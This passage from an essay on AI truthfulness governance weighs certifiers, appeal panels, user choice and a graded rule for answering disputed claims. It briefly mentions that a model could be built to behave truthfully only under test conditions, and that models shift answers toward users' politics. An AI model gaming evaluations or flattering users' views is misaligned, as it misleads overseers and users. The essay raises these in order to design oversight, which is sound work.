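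Neither institution would penalise every false statement. Evans and colleagues suggest penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. In early 2021, a model's claim that scientists had disproved a laboratory origin for COVID-19 might well have failed this standard, but a claim that most virologists favoured a natural origin would have passed, even if the virus turns out to have come from a laboratory.

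Certifiers would need extensive access to the model and some guarantee that the company releases the version they tested. They would also have to watch for cheating. Evans and colleagues warn that a developer could build a model that is truthful except under conditions a tester is unlikely to create, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. Adjudicators need less access, but they have to review a great many statements.

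Evans and colleagues warn that their proposal is open to capture. A faction could appoint friendly judges, who rule in its favour on a few political claims. Later judges might treat those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the first judges had approved as truthful. The bias could then outlast everyone who introduced it. A government could also use certifiers to require what Evans and colleagues call "brainwashed" systems.

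They suggest that adjudicators shouldn't rely heavily on precedent, and that AI systems should remain free to propose unconventional theories as long as they don't present those theories as established. Several competing evaluators would also be safer than one. If a university, a consumer group and a conservative think tank all tested the same model, a company couldn't satisfy them all by pleasing a single funder, and readers could see where the three disagreed.

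Nobody has built the full system, but companies sometimes let outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic is giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. That arrangement concerns safety, but similar access would let a team inspect the instructions to raters and any synthetic articles used in training, which disclosure alone may never reveal. The team could also measure how often a model rejects true claims, a figure missing from the immunization experiment. The team's independence would depend on whether the company could end the team's access after a critical report.

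### User choice

A company that doesn't want to settle a dispute can let users choose between several models or adjust the viewpoint of a single model. OpenAI writes in *Collective alignment* that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults for different value systems. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 79% of participants wanted some control over system prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

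Letting users choose works well for values. A Catholic and a secular humanist could each ask for arguments about euthanasia that begin from their own moral assumptions. Choice also reduces the company's power, because no single default applies to everyone.

Letting users choose how a model answers contested questions works badly for facts. If a company offered a "vaccine-sceptical" setting that stopped denying a link between vaccines and autism, the people most likely to choose it would be those who most needed the correct answer, and their children would bear part of the risk. Widespread use of such settings would sort people by belief, and each group's assistant would confidently tell them they were right. Models already shift their answers towards their users' politics without being asked, so a setting could make this problem worse.

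A company can limit the damage by letting users adjust which values and arguments come first, but not which factual claims the model affirms. Under any setting, the model would report the same average SAT scores for each group and the same evidence on each explanation for the differences. A user could ask to read the case for family income before the case for discrimination. Users should also choose the setting themselves. In the survey, 14% preferred automatic adaptation, but people whose assistant adapts to their views this way may not know that others get different answers.

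### A graded rule

All these arrangements need a rule for what the model should answer in the meantime. The most defensible rule is to assert what the evidence has settled, report disagreement where informed people disagree, and show the evidence in both cases. Evans and colleagues similarly suspect that, on controversial claims, AI systems should be free to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats.

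To apply the rule, a developer first separates a claim into its parts, as the imagined panel did with the laboratory theory. The developer then sorts the parts by the evidence for each and decides in advance what would change the answer.

| Claim | Standing answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | No, with the large studies and a plain account of how small an effect they could have missed | Several large, well-designed studies that find a link |
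| COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Unsettled, with an animal origin best supported and key records missing | The laboratory's records, or an infected animal traced to the market |
| Racism explains the test-score gap | The measured gap as fact, then each explanation with the evidence for and against it | Research that separates the causes, though people may still disagree about what counts as racism |
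| Euthanasia should be legal | The main arguments on each side, and the record of safeguards where it is legal | Evidence could change the facts in the answer but couldn't settle the question |

In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues had people read news and statistics with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal hedges lowered it more. Companies that fear losing users' trust by admitting uncertainty should therefore lose less of it with an answer that gives the range of effects a study could have missed than with one that says "some uncertainty remains".

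The experiment with the public's constitution suggests that training can produce roughly this pattern, since that model was firm about the moon landing and reticent about politics. Developers can also measure whether a model's confidence is justified. If it gives each of 100 claims an 80% probability, about 80 should turn out to be true. This check works for forecasts and for disputes that are eventually settled, but not for questions that stay open for decades.

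The rule's weak point is that it relies on the developer to sort settled questions from disputed ones. A developer who wants to avoid trouble can call a settled question disputed, and one with an agenda can call a disputed question settled. The rule doesn't prevent this, but it makes it easier to spot, because the developer has to state the evidence and what would change the answer.

### How the arrangements compare

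The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence above, and a badly run version of any arrangement would do worse.

| Arrangement | Competence | Public reasons | Contestability | Correction | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No direct effect | Strong | Critics get evidence but no right to a reply | Helps outsiders spot errors | None |
| Appeal panel | Depends on its members | Strong if it publishes rulings | Strong | Strong with short deadlines | Weak if the company picks the members |
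| Public participation | Good for rules, poor for facts | Moderate | Moderate | Slow | Limited while the company has the final say |
| Agreement across divides | Good when agreement comes | Strong, since anyone can check the formula | Strong for raters | Often late or absent | Strong |
| Independent evaluators | Strong | Strong if they publish | Weak for ordinary users | Moderate | Depends on funding and access |
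| User choice | Weak | Weak | Users can leave but not change the answer | None | Spreads power without removing it |
| Graded rule | Strong if well calibrated | Strong | Moderate | Strong, since the conditions for change are public | None |

A company could adopt the graded rule and publish its standing answers within months, without anyone's permission. The public could then examine its reasons, but the company would still be judging its own work. An appeal panel or outside evaluators would address that, though the company would have to spend money and give up some control. Participation and cross-party rating are most useful for writing the rules the panel applies and for testing whether its wording is fair.

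American law can probably compel only the disclosure. A statute that forced a company to obey an outside panel's rulings on the origin of a virus would conflict with the editorial rights that courts have given newspapers and may extend to AI companies. Customers can demand more than legislators can. A school district or a hospital chain could refuse to buy a model unless the developer published its standing answers and accepted appeals from pupils, parents or patients. Public buyers would have to avoid using these conditions to punish a company for its views, but a requirement to hear appeals doesn't favour any particular answer.
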